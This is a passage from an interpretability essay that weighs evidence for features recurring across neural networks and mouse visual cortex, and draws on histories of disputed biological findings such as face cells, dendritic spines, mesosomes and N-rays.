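Finally, researchers usually analyze all the networks the same way, so a latent that exists only because of the SAE's loss, like the earlier one for blue squares, could turn up in every network.

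Features in two networks can be highly correlated without being the same feature. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector, which would be highly correlated on ordinary photographs. A better test than correlation would be to describe the feature carefully in each network and then check whether similar weights build it.

A feature that doesn't recur in other networks can still be real. When researchers train a quirk into one model, the quirk exists in that model and affects its behavior, even though other models lack it. Networks with limited capacity may also differ in which of the less important features they store. Failure to recur is therefore evidence against a claim about language models in general, but much weaker evidence against a claim about Pythia alone.

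### High-low frequency detectors

Curve detectors recur in several image classifiers, but researchers might have guessed that a vision network would detect curves. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, describe a feature they had not expected. In mixed3a, an early layer of InceptionV1, 15 of the 256 neurons respond when one side of a small image patch has fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other is smooth or blurred (low spatial frequency).

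They tested this description in three ways:

- **Optimised images.** The images that most excited these neurons always had fine patterns on one side and coarse ones on the other, even when the optimisation also rewarded variety.
- **Photographs.** Many of the top photographs showed a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others showed the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. The neurons therefore respond to changes in frequency, whether or not an object ends there.
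- **Artificial patterns.** Schubert and colleagues varied the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron preferred a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

As with the curve detectors, the weights provide a different kind of evidence. A detector could get its orientation from earlier neurons that already respond to contrasts at particular angles, or it could combine earlier neurons that ignore angle and place them on opposite sides. The weights mostly fit the second design. The strongest connections came from two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones, and these were the same two groups for every detector. In simplified form, the weight from earlier neuron c at position p is

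w(c, p) ≈ h(c)H(p) + l(c)L(p).

Here h(c) and l(c) are how strongly neuron c belongs to the fine and coarse groups, and H(p) and L(p) map where each group excites or inhibits the detector. The two maps were almost exact opposites, so fine texture excites the detector where coarse texture inhibits it. On new artificial textures, the fine group responded to fine patterns and the coarse group to coarse ones, mostly regardless of angle.

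InceptionV1 has a bottleneck between these layers that may make the two groups look cleaner, but Schubert and colleagues found similar groups in networks without it. They also found that, in the next layer, eight of the 20 neurons with the strongest weights from the detectors help to detect boundaries. This supports the claim that the network uses the detectors, although the evidence comes from reading weights and not from removing the detectors.

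The same kind of neuron appeared in three other image classifiers, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. In each one, a family of detectors covered all orientations and sat between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. This agreement in depth is less precise than it seems, because AlexNet has only about eight layers and its neighbouring layers would be at roughly 14% and 43%. More impressively, the detectors' weights again separated into a fine group and a coarse group in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and a version of InceptionV3. This comes close to meeting the stricter test that Olah and colleagues had asked for.

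But all these networks were trained on photographs. Schubert and colleagues found three candidate detectors in a version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet, but those pictures are photographs too. Cameras blur whatever is out of focus, so blurred backgrounds may be part of the reason all these networks learned the feature. It would still be a real feature, but a network trained on line drawings might not have it. Schubert and colleagues accept that one could construct a dataset on which the detectors don't arise.

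### Two-part receptive fields in mice

Mice don't learn to see from photographs, so finding the feature in a mouse would rule out more explanations than finding it in another image classifier. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Each V1 neuron responds to a small part of the view, its *receptive field*. The textbook types are simple cells, which respond to an edge at a particular position, and complex cells, which respond to an edge at a particular angle anywhere in the field.

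The experiment had four steps:

1. Ding and colleagues showed awake mice 5,100 photographs from ImageNet and recorded thousands of neurons, using a fluorescent signal that follows their activity.
2. Overnight, they trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's response to any image. On new photographs, its predictions had a median correlation of 0.71 with the real responses, after a correction for noise in the neurons.
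3. They used this model to create the image that should excite a given neuron most. They also created 20 *varied exciting inputs*, which differed from each other as much as possible while each still produced at least 85% of the maximum response in the model.
4. The next day, they showed these images to the same neurons in the same mice.

In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, not far below the predicted 85%. As a control, Ding and colleagues randomly altered the best image, keeping the altered images closer to it, pixel by pixel, than the varied images were. These controls produced only 55% of the response to the varied images.

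For many neurons, one part of the receptive field contained the same pattern in all the varied images, while the other part could contain any crop from a particular texture. To check this, Ding and colleagues built images with this two-part structure. In living mice, these produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, compared with 31% for images that filled the whole field with texture. Both parts contributed, since blanking out the fixed part of the best image reduced the response to 74% and blanking out the textured part reduced it to 33%. Electrode recordings gave similar measurements, which makes an error in the imaging unlikely.

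The comparison with high-low frequency detectors also depends on the two parts preferring different spatial frequencies. In 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the textured part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues then took bird outlines from photographs and filled the bird and the background with stripes. For 99.1% of the neurons, the most exciting image contained a boundary. The stripes on its two sides differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in angle for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred images without a boundary, so the procedure doesn't automatically produce this preference.

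However, they showed the striped images only to the model, not to the mice. Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, says in Bernstein Network's *How mice see* (2026) that the predicted best images "are not fantasies of our AI model". The experiments support this for the images the mice saw, but not for the preference for striped boundaries. The model is also a convolutional network fitted to responses to ImageNet photographs, so this part of the evidence isn't fully independent of the image classifiers.

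### How close the match is, and whether anyone predicted it

Ding and colleagues write that the two-part fields closely parallel high-low frequency detectors, and suggest that artificial and biological vision may share a way of finding boundaries. Both kinds of neuron combine finer detail on one side with coarser patterns on the other. However, the detectors are a small family in InceptionV1, about 6% of the layer, while the two-part structure seems to be common in mouse V1. The groups of neurons that build the detectors respond to fine or coarse patterns in general, but the mouse neurons are more selective about texture. Replacing a mouse neuron's preferred texture with one that suited another neuron reduced its response to 74%. About a fifth of the mouse neurons preferred boundaries with no change in frequency.

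Schubert and colleagues didn't test for the defining property of the mouse neurons, which is that one side tolerates shifts and the other doesn't. The mouse paper compares the two kinds of neuron only in its discussion, so the match is only a similarity between two descriptions. A direct test would involve generating varied inputs that excite the 15 neurons in InceptionV1, checking whether those neurons have a fixed side and a shifting side, and showing living mice the artificial patterns that Schubert and colleagues used.

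In April 2025, Ding and colleagues suggested in the abstract of their preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. The published abstract doesn't mention artificial networks.

The mouse result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. In March 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if artificial networks predicted an unknown feature and biologists then found it. They added that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. The first version of the mouse preprint appeared three years later. But nobody had specified which animal would have the feature, in which cells or in how many of them, and Ding and colleagues describe a broad search for whatever variation the neurons tolerate, not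 a test of that suggestion.

The two groups weren't entirely separate either. Olah and colleagues thanked Sophia Sanborn for discussing links with neuroscience, and Sanborn co-wrote the 2026 paper. The finding probably didn't depend on this connection, because the 2023 preprint already reported the two-part fields and didn't list Sanborn as an author. InceptionV1 has so many families of neurons that a new type of brain cell might well resemble one of them by chance, but people had named this one in advance, so the early suggestion still has some value. It was a good guess, though well short of the confirmed prediction that Olah and colleagues had in mind.

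### Matching neurons and latents

Schubert and colleagues identified counterparts by studying individual neurons, which is too slow for thousands of features. Within one network, researchers can compare directions by their cosine similarity. This doesn't work across networks, because the coordinates of one network's activity have no meaning in another, and the layers may not even have the same width. Researchers therefore usually compare *when* two neurons or latents are active. If their activations on the same series of tokens are aₜ and bₜ, with averages ā and b̄, the correlation is

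r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(bₜ − b̄)²).

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) was an early comparison of features across image classifiers. It matched neurons one to one, one to many, and in groups, because a feature might occupy one neuron in one network and several in another. According to *Agent Embeddings* (2018), it found that networks reliably learned simple edge detectors in their early layers, but more semantic features sometimes differed.

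The figure for language models is less encouraging. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared every pair of neurons across five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds, using 100 million tokens, and found consistent counterparts for only 1 to 5% of neurons. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, and some had recognizable functions, such as switching off attention heads. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that such neurons appear early in training, over 80% persist to later checkpoints, and removing them makes predictions significantly worse.

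The 1 to 5% is a share of neurons, not of features. If superposition spreads each feature over many neurons, two networks could share all their features but have hardly any matching neurons. This is a reason to compare SAE latents instead.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared several pairs of related models, matching each latent with the most highly correlated latent in the other model. They then dropped latents for punctuation and the like, pairs with no top word in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. The filters were strict, so some of the other 80% may also have had counterparts. The sample was also small. The Pythia models were compared on 30,000 tokens, so a latent active on one token in 10,000 would be active about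 three times, too few for a reliable match.

For the pairs that remained, Lan and colleagues checked whether the latents' directions were arranged similarly in both models. For one pair of layers in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the similarity score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired the latents at random. The results were mixed for country names, the group closest to the citation latent. The score was 0.72 between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, compared with 0.14 for shuffled pairs. It was 0.39 between two Gemma models, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

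### One dictionary for several models

A newer approach avoids matching by training one SAE on several models at once. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, did this with four language models of about a billion parameters each, from different developers. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but latent number 500, for example, is meant to stand for the same thing in all four. During about half of the training, the SAE chooses the active latents jointly, by adding up the four models' activations after scaling each model's to length one:

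a₁/‖a₁‖ + a₂/‖a₂‖ + a₃/‖a₃‖ + a₄/‖a₄‖

It keeps the latents with the largest totals and uses them for every model. The rest of the time, one randomly chosen model selects the latents for all four.

When each model selected its own latents after training, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variation in the activations, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. Its latents' activations were 1.8 times as correlated across models as those of separate SAEs that the researchers matched afterwards.

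Some of this agreement comes from the method. As Ognev and colleagues point out, when latents are selected jointly across models, a latent that is active in one model tends to be active in all of them. An earlier method, SPARC, had higher correlations than theirs under joint selection, but lower ones when latents were selected separately for each model. For Gemma-3, the variation that SPARC accounted for fell from 63% to 25% under separate selection.

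Selection alone doesn't fully remove the problem, because the training loss also rewards latents from one model that can rebuild the activity of the others. The experiment is good evidence that one dictionary can describe four models with little loss, but weaker evidence that the models have the same units, because a single training loss shaped the latents for all four.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) includes a model, OLMo, that the SAE was not trained on. Adapters translate each model's activity into a common format, which a single SAE encodes using 32 of its 32,768 latents at a time. When two models were given the same text, about 0.6 of the latents active in either model were active in both. That means they shared about 24 of their 32 active latents, since 24 / (32 + 32 − 24) = 0.6, whereas two random sets of 32 would share 0.03 latents on average. The overlap was just as high for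 OLMo, and one latent was active on nationality terms in every model shown. But OLMo's activity also went through an adapter, so the translation may account for part of the agreement.

### Comparing whole representations

Other researchers compare whole layers without identifying any features. The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) holds that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even between image and text networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that much of the evidence for this is an artifact of the similarity measures.

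One problem is width. Many measures give a positive score to representations that have nothing to do with each other, and the score grows with the number of neurons. For two layers of independent random numbers, each with d neurons, one popular measure (linear CKA) gives roughly

d / (n + d)

on n inputs. With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.43 for layers of 768 neurons and 0.80 for layers of 4,096, although the true similarity is zero in both cases.

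Deeper networks also have more chances of a high score, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a null model. They shuffle the inputs for one network, so that its response to one input is paired with the other network's response to a different one, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They count only similarity above the level found in the shuffled data. After this correction, the convergence in measures of overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still agreed about which inputs are close neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. Chance has little effect on agreement about neighbours, since two unrelated networks would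 share only about 1% of each input's 10 nearest neighbours among 1,000 inputs.

Two networks can place the same inputs close together without sharing any particular feature, and this similarity might even make a spurious feature seem to recur. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT gave convincing patterns because BERT places similar sentences close together. If a second network groups the same sentences, some direction in it may pick out the same group even though neither network has a feature for the pattern. Researchers could measure how often this happens by taking random directions in one network and searching for matches in the other. If random directions have matches as often as a latent does, the latent's match is poor evidence that both networks learned the feature.

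## Rejected findings that proved right and accepted findings that proved false

Biologists have sometimes doubted or ignored a finding for years before other methods confirmed it. Researchers might cite these cases to defend a surprising feature in a neural network. Face-selective neurons are the closest parallel, because researchers discovered them much as they now find features, by recording from single units and looking for what excited each one most.

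### Neurons that respond to faces

In the 1960s, Charles Gross and colleagues began recording from single neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. Damage to this area makes it hard for monkeys to learn to tell objects apart, though their basic eyesight stays normal. One neuron responded to nothing on the projection screen until the researchers waved a hand in front of the screen. They spent the next 12 hours testing paper cutouts. No simple physical property explained which cutouts the neuron responded to, but it responded more strongly the more a cutout looked to them like the shadow of a monkey's hand. They published this in 1969, and in 1972 they briefly reported that photographs of faces were the best stimuli they could find for a few other neurons.

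Few of Gross's colleagues seem to have believed these findings, but for about a decade nobody published an attempt to confirm or refute them. The delay was 12 years counting from the hand neuron, or 10 years from the first report on faces to the first detailed study by another team. It would be misleading to say that neuroscientists rejected the findings, since the journal *Science* published the first paper and Gross continued to receive grants. Unlike a series of failed replications, the lack of replications was no evidence for or against face cells.

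### A joke about grandmothers

*Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) reprints a story that Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a brain surgeon finds 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother and destroys them in a patient obsessed with his own mother. The patient can still think about mothers in general but no longer has any idea of his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

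The name caught on for a hypothetical neuron that responds to one person or thing, however it appears. Textbooks came to use it mostly as a straw man when introducing the rival theory, in which a pattern of activity across many neurons represents each object. But the Polish neuroscientist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed such neurons in 1967. He predicted that some would respond to faces and others to hands, and correctly suggested IT cortex as a place to look. Gross thinks that knowing about Konorski's idea probably prepared his group to notice the cells, and the finding was not very surprising, at least to them.

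Face cells aren't grandmother cells in the strict sense, because even the most selective ones usually respond to many faces, though more weakly to some than others. Someone could therefore reject grandmother cells and still accept face cells. The joke made this harder to see, because people often cited face cells as evidence for grandmother cells. It may have encouraged disbelief in face cells, but it may also have drawn attention to them. The histories don't show that it caused the ten years of neglect.

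Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, argues that nobody ever defined "grandmother cell" precisely. It was unclear whether such a cell should respond to one's own grandmother or to any grandmother, and whether her voice or perfume should also activate it. Researchers later found neurons in people that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. These neurons also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, which suggests that they reflect learned associations more than they detect one person. Barwich concludes that grandmother cells are a failed idea. Roy (2020) disputes this in a commentary on her paper.

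### Controls, confirmation and a changed description

*Stimulus-Selective Properties of Inferior Temporal Neurons in the Macaque* (Desimone, Albright, Gross and colleagues, 1984) includes many of the tests that the early reports lacked. The researchers first sampled 151 neurons across a wide region of IT cortex and tested each one with bars, edges and 14 objects, including a model head, a hand, a banana, a snake and a spider. Of the 110 neurons that responded well enough to study, 44 showed no clear preference. Three responded best to faces and two to hands. Another 28 preferred some objects to others for reasons the researchers couldn't work out.

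They then recorded from 50 neurons in a small zone deep in a groove of the temporal lobe, where earlier work had found face cells. Seventeen responded strongly to the model head and weakly or not at all to the other objects. None of the other 33 responded strongly to anything, so no neuron in the sample was selective for the banana or the snake.

Face cells were thus common in one small zone and rare elsewhere. If 3 in 151 neurons are face cells, a laboratory that samples 50 has a chance of

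(148/151)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.37

of finding none. A single failure to replicate would have been weak evidence against them.

Desimone and colleagues also considered other explanations. Faces might have aroused the monkeys, but the face cells didn't respond to a snake or a spider, which had upset monkeys in their home cages. Some face cells also responded more to a front view and others to a profile, which arousal wouldn't explain. The cells might instead have responded to a simple detail, such as a line of a certain length. But they responded to real faces, plastic models and photographs, to both human and monkey faces, and at many sizes and positions. Removing the eyes or the snout weakened the response, and rearranging the parts of the face nearly abolished it, even though many of the lines and edges remained.

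These tests also guarded against lucky matches in a large search. The researchers chose the cells in the second experiment by their responses to the objects, then tested them on new images in random order, at least ten times each. If the original preference had been a fluke, it should have disappeared.

Perrett, Rolls and Caan published an independent study of face cells in 1982. They used awake monkeys whose eyes could move, while Desimone and colleagues used anaesthetised and immobilised ones, so neither anaesthesia nor eye movements could explain both results. Both groups recorded from single neurons, so this was more a replication under different conditions than a test by a different method.

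Evidence from other methods came later. In the 1990s, brain scans showed that some areas of the human temporal lobe respond more to faces than to other images, and scans of monkeys then showed similar areas. In 2006, Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues used scans to choose where to record in monkeys, and found that 97% of the visually responsive neurons in one such area responded much more strongly to faces than to other images. In the same year, Afraz, Kiani and Esteky trained monkeys to judge whether very noisy images showed a face. Passing a weak current through clusters of face cells made the monkeys more likely to choose "face". This supports the claim that the brain uses these cells to recognize faces, which recordings alone could not establish.

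The description has changed more than the evidence for existence. In 2017, Chang and Tsao described each face by 50 numbers for its shape and appearance, f₁ to f₅₀, and found that a face cell's response was roughly a weighted sum:

response ≈ w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₅₀f₅₀ + constant

On one account, a face cell measures a face's position along one direction in a space of possible faces, and many cells together identify the person. Two faces could look very different and still excite a cell about equally if they had the same position along its direction. In 2023, Vinken and colleagues found that a neuron's responses to objects other than faces predicted how strongly it preferred faces. The cells may therefore respond to more general visual properties that faces happen to have.

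"Responds to faces" is still a useful label, but it no longer seems to be the best account of what the cells compute. Desimone and colleagues had allowed for this. They wrote that "hands" was the most appropriate description for their two hand cells for the time being, but that a simpler sensory feature might eventually explain the responses. They said similar arguments applied to the face cells.

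### Two structures seen with Golgi's stain

Leading anatomists thought dendritic spines were artifacts, whereas nobody had published a case that face cells were. Dendritic spines are tiny bumps on the branches through which neurons receive signals. Santiago Ramón y Cajal described the spines in 1888 in bird brains, using Camillo Golgi's stain, which fills a few neurons with a dark silver compound.

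Cajal at first suspected that the spines he saw on neurons' branches were silver crystals, but he changed his mind because they appeared consistently, even in very clean preparations. According to DeFelipe (2015), in *The dendritic spine story*, Golgi and the respected anatomist Albert von Kölliker continued to regard them as artifacts and drew the branches without them. *The Original Histological Slides of Camillo Golgi and His Discoveries* shows that spines are visible in Golgi's own slides. Yuste (2015), in *The discovery of dendritic spines by Cajal*, still finds the doubts understandable, because the stain gave variable results for reasons nobody understood and Cajal himself dismissed some other swellings on neurons as artifacts.

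In 1895, a researcher named Meyer used a different stain, methylene blue, and found no spines. Cajal repeated the procedure and saw that it left the branches too pale for spines to show up. He modified the stain, and in 1896 he reported spines with methylene blue as well.

Modifying a method until it gives the expected result is risky, so Cajal's success alone would have been weak evidence. But other researchers saw spines too, using methylene blue. The spines also appeared on the same parts of the neuron in every species Cajal studied, and were missing from the cell body and the start of the axon, the fibre that carries signals away. There is no obvious reason why crystals formed by accident would follow this pattern.

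Golgi included spines in a drawing in 1901 but didn't mention them in the text, and he expressed doubts about them again in his Nobel lecture of 1906. Cajal had also proposed that neurons make contact at the spines. Electron microscope images confirmed this in 1959, about seventy years after he first reported spines, whereas a second method had supported their existence after eight.

In 1898, Golgi also used his stain to find a net-like structure inside neurons, now called the Golgi apparatus. Biologists argued for over 50 years about whether it was real, as Farquhar and Palade (1998) recount in *The Golgi apparatus*. Some doubted it because it wasn't visible in living cells, and the stain was hard to reproduce and darkened many other structures. In the 1950s, electron microscopes revealed stacks of flattened membranes where the stain had shown the apparatus.

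The two methods were not fully independent. *Golgi apparatus analyzed by cryo-electron microscopy* points out that routine electron microscopy also depends on depositing heavy metals in the cell. A different kind of evidence came in the 1960s. Biochemists isolated the apparatus and found a particular enzyme concentrated in it, and other researchers traced radioactive sugars into it. Golgi had therefore found a real structure, but his stain showed only part of it. When researchers adapted the stain for the electron microscope, it darkened only one side of the stack.

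### New neurons in adult brains

In the 1960s, Joseph Altman gave rats a radioactive substance that dividing cells build into their DNA. He later found it in cells that looked like neurons, including some in the hippocampus, an area important for memory. Most neuroscientists believed that mammals grow no new neurons as adults. Small neurons are easy to confuse with *glia*, supporting cells that do divide in adults, so Altman's method left doubt about whether the cells were neurons.

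Michael Kaplan's work with an electron microscope supported Altman's finding in the late 1970s, but broad acceptance came only in the 1990s. By then, researchers could mark both newly made DNA and proteins typical of neurons in the same cell, which helped them distinguish new neurons from glia.

Whether adult humans form new neurons is still unsettled. In 1998, Eriksson and colleagues found new neurons in the hippocampus of cancer patients who had received a DNA marker while alive. Twenty years later, Sorrells and colleagues found that young neurons became rare during childhood and detected none in adults, while Boldrini and colleagues reported thousands in adults, even in old age. Part of the dispute is about how long the proteins that mark young neurons remain detectable after death and in preservative. In 2025, Dumitru and colleagues reported dividing precursors of neurons in adult human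 brains, based partly on gene activity in individual cells. This strengthens the case that some new neurons form, but it doesn't settle how many do or whether they matter.

In 1999, Gross, Elizabeth Gould and others reported new neurons in adult macaques' neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Two years later, Kornack and Rakic found new cells there but no new neurons. In 2006, Bhardwaj and colleagues estimated the age of human neocortical neurons from carbon-14 released by nuclear tests, and found no sign that any had formed in adulthood. Face cells and new cortical neurons both contradicted what many neuroscientists expected, but later work supported only the face cells.

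### Mesosomes

Researchers accepted mesosomes more readily than any of these findings. Mesosomes were pouches of membrane that electron microscopists began to see inside bacteria in 1953. Bacteria lack the mitochondria that supply energy in more complex cells and the machinery that separates chromosomes when those cells divide. Researchers proposed that mesosomes served both functions. An influential 1963 model proposed that bacterial DNA was attached to the cell membrane, and many images showed mesosomes touching the DNA.

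Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, recalls how he came to doubt that mesosomes were real. Researchers usually treated bacteria with a chemical fixative, osmium tetroxide, before slicing them. Around 1967, Nanninga began to use a newer technique, which freezes the cells, breaks them open and makes a metal replica of the broken surface. In 1968 he still published a paper on the structure of mesosomes in frozen bacteria, but he eventually concluded that frozen cells had no mesosomes unless he had treated the cells with osmium tetroxide before freezing them.

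*The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a memoir by a colleague of Nanninga, describes the same contrast between fixed and unfixed cells. At conferences, Nanninga met disbelief and "sometimes outspoken hostility". He softened the wording of his 1971 paper, which advised only some care in drawing conclusions from chemically fixed cells. According to *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (Hudson, 2003), microbiologists gave up mesosomes in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

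The pouches were physically present in the cells under the microscope. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports similar structures in bacteria damaged by a toxin, and mentions others in bacteria treated with antibiotics. Osmium tetroxide probably disturbed the membrane in a comparable way. If so, the images accurately showed cells that the preparation had changed. Strong steering can similarly distort a network's activity.

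Philosophers disagree about what the mesosome case implies for robustness. In 1993, Nicolas Rasmussen argued that robustness had failed as a test of what is real, because for 15 years microscopists had treated images from a variety of preparations as evidence for mesosomes. Culp replied in *Defending Robustness* (1994) that agreement between methods had helped to refute the existence of mesosomes, or at least could have. Hudson, who rejects robustness in general, argued in *Mesosomes* (1999) that microbiologists had instead relied on procedures they had reason to think reliable.

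If the preparations shared a chemical step that could produce the pouches, the early agreement was weaker than it looked, more like agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds but the same loss. A simple count of methods in 1970 would have favoured mesosomes. Allchin (2022) summed up the danger of relying on repetition alone in a title, *The Very Reproducible (But Illusory) Mesosome*. Nanninga's evidence was strong because he varied the suspected cause, and the mesosomes appeared or disappeared with it. This gives Hudson a good argument against counting methods, but it doesn't show that agreement is worthless, because a technique without chemical fixation was the kind of independent check that defenders of robustness recommend.

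### N-rays

A false finding can gather many confirmations in physics too. In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. His evidence was that a faint spark or glowing screen looked slightly brighter in a dark room when the rays supposedly hit it. Many scientists in France reported seeing the effect, and some reported N-rays coming from nerves and muscles. Several leading physicists in other countries tried to reproduce the effect and saw nothing.

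The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. In one experiment, an aluminium prism was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum. As a negative control, Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the observer continued to report the same spectrum. Most physicists outside France soon lost interest in the rays. The confirmations had all depended on people judging tiny changes in brightness while knowing what they were supposed to see.

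| Finding | First method | Objection | Decisive evidence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face cells | Recording single neurons | Little published; mostly neglect | Controls, a second team, then scans and stimulation | 10 years to the first independent study |
| Dendritic spines | Golgi's silver stain | Silver crystals | Methylene blue; later, electron microscopy | 8 years for existence, about 70 for function |
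| Golgi apparatus | Golgi's silver stain | Unreliable stain; invisible in living cells | Electron microscopy, then biochemistry | Over 50 years |
| New neurons in adult animals | Radioactive DNA label | The cells might be glia | Labels for new DNA and neuronal proteins together | About 30 years; human case still open |
| Mesosomes (withdrawn) | Electron microscopy of fixed cells | Damage from fixation | Frozen cells with and without fixative | About 25 years |
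| N-rays (withdrawn) | Brightness judged by eye | Others could not see the effect | Secret removal of the prism | About 1 year |

### The argument from past rejections

These histories suggest an argument for taking a doubted feature seriously:

1. Scientists have doubted findings that proved to be true.
2. Scientists doubt this finding.
3. Therefore, this finding has a good chance of being true.

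Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because knowing that some true findings were doubted isn't enough to work out how many doubted findings are true.

To see how different these can be, suppose that scientists report 1,000 surprising findings, of which 50 are true. Suppose also that other scientists initially reject 60% of the true findings and 90% of the false ones. They then reject 30 true findings and 855 false ones, so the share of rejected findings that are true is

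30 / (30 + 855) ≈ 3.4%.

The share of rejected findings that are true is lower than the 5% among all 1,000, so in this example rejection is mild evidence against a finding, even though scientists wrongly reject most of the true ones. Rejection would be evidence for a finding only if scientists rejected true findings more often than false ones, which would make them worse than chance at judging findings.

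The numbers are invented, but they also show why the argument is tempting. Suppose people still tell the stories of half of the 30 vindicated findings, but of only 1% of the 855 that scientists rightly rejected. They would remember 15 vindicated findings and about 9 rightly rejected ones, so about 64% of the remembered rejections would be mistakes, compared with 3.4% of all rejections. Someone who learned about science from these stories would greatly overestimate the chance that a rejected finding is true.

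The cases in the table are all well known, so we can't estimate the usual rate of vindication from the four out of six here. Mesosomes and N-rays are also unusual among false findings, because many scientists accepted them at first. Historians rarely write about ordinary false findings, which one laboratory reports and nobody can reproduce.

Another problem with the argument is that people can judge the evidence well and still be wrong about a finding, so the doubters did not necessarily make a mistake. The main evidence for dendritic spines in 1890 came from an unpredictable stain that was known to leave deposits, and the main evidence for mesosomes in 1965 came from chemically treated cells. A biologist who waited in both cases for a method without the suspected flaw would have accepted spines a few years late and never accepted mesosomes.

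This defence doesn't cover every doubter. Golgi had less excuse for questioning spines in 1906 than in 1890, because by then methylene blue had shown them too. The hostility to Nanninga is also hard to justify, since his comparison was simple and others could repeat it. Doubt was most reasonable when the doubter named a possible error that someone could test. Cajal could check whether the bumps were silver crystals, whereas Gross faced a general disbelief in face cells that gave him nothing to test.

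### What to do with a surprising finding

A surprising finding has a low prior probability, so it needs stronger evidence than an expected one, but a limited amount of evidence can still make it probable. Suppose a feature has a prior probability of 1%, and passing a test multiplies the odds by 16, as in an earlier example. One pass raises the odds from 1/99 to 16/99, a probability of about 14%. A second pass, on an independent test of the same quality, raises the odds to 256/99, a probability of about 72%.

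After the first pass, announcing the feature would be a mistake, but so would dismissing it. The probability that it is real has risen 14-fold, and passing one more good test could make it more likely than not. If researchers had reasoned this way in 1972, they might not have waited a decade to look for face cells. A second method is especially valuable at this stage because its result can give people reason to believe in the feature more or less.

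If the second method finds nothing, researchers need to know whether it could have found the feature. Meyer's stain was too pale to show spines, and some preserved tissue may no longer show young neurons. Similarly, an SAE with a small dictionary could lack a latent for a feature the network has. The second method should first detect something similar that is known to be present. For example, Cajal's stain could have been tested on other fine details of the same branches.

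Surprise is also an unreliable guide to which findings need checking, because false findings such as mesosomes and N-rays fitted what many scientists expected. Mesosomes seemed plausible because bacteria appeared to need something like them. N-rays came soon after the discoveries of X-rays in 1895 and radioactivity in 1896, when another new kind of ray would not have seemed strange.

Researchers looking for deception in a language model may likewise find a "deception" latent easy to believe, because they already expect the model to represent deception. They may have good reasons to expect this, but those reasons support the claim that the model represents deception somehow much more than the claim that this particular latent does. If the only evidence for the latent is one description and a handful of examples, the finding needs the same controls as a more surprising one.

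### Why networks should take less time

Biologists often had to wait for new instruments. No microscope in 1898 could resolve the membranes of the Golgi apparatus, and the neuronal markers that Altman needed to combine with his DNA label were not available until the 1990s. Researchers who study neural networks can already run many of the tests they need. For an open model such as Pythia-160M, anyone can download the weights, record every activation on any text, and train another SAE on the same layer.

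Interpretability researchers can also make exact comparisons that biologists could not. They can run the same input through a network twice and change a single latent the second time, so any difference between the runs comes from that change (apart from small numerical variations in some systems). Nanninga had to compare fixed bacteria with other bacteria he had left unfixed. Every laboratory that downloads Pythia can also study the same neurons, whereas Desimone and colleagues could sample only a few hundred neurons and could not send a face cell to another laboratory.

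Reading a network's activations doesn't damage them, so interpretability has no direct counterpart to the fixative that produced mesosomes. Artifacts can still come from the sparse autoencoder, the choice of text or the label. But researchers can run the same steps on a network with random weights, which is a better negative control than most biologists have had. Neuroscientists, for example, can't compare a brain with one that has the same anatomy but has learned nothing.

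These advantages have limits. Outside researchers usually can't inspect the weights of the most capable commercial models, and retraining a large model to see whether a feature recurs can be very expensive. Even complete recordings can be misinterpreted. Jonas and Kording had the state of every transistor and still got misleading results from standard methods. Companies also replace their models often, so if a feature takes ten years to confirm, its model may no longer be in use.

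The long delays in biology don't justify leaving a feature untested in a small open model. If someone doubts the citation latent because it failed to reappear with a second seed, a researcher can directly test its label and its effect on Pythia's predictions rather than argue from the history of face cells.

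## When to accept a feature, and for what purpose

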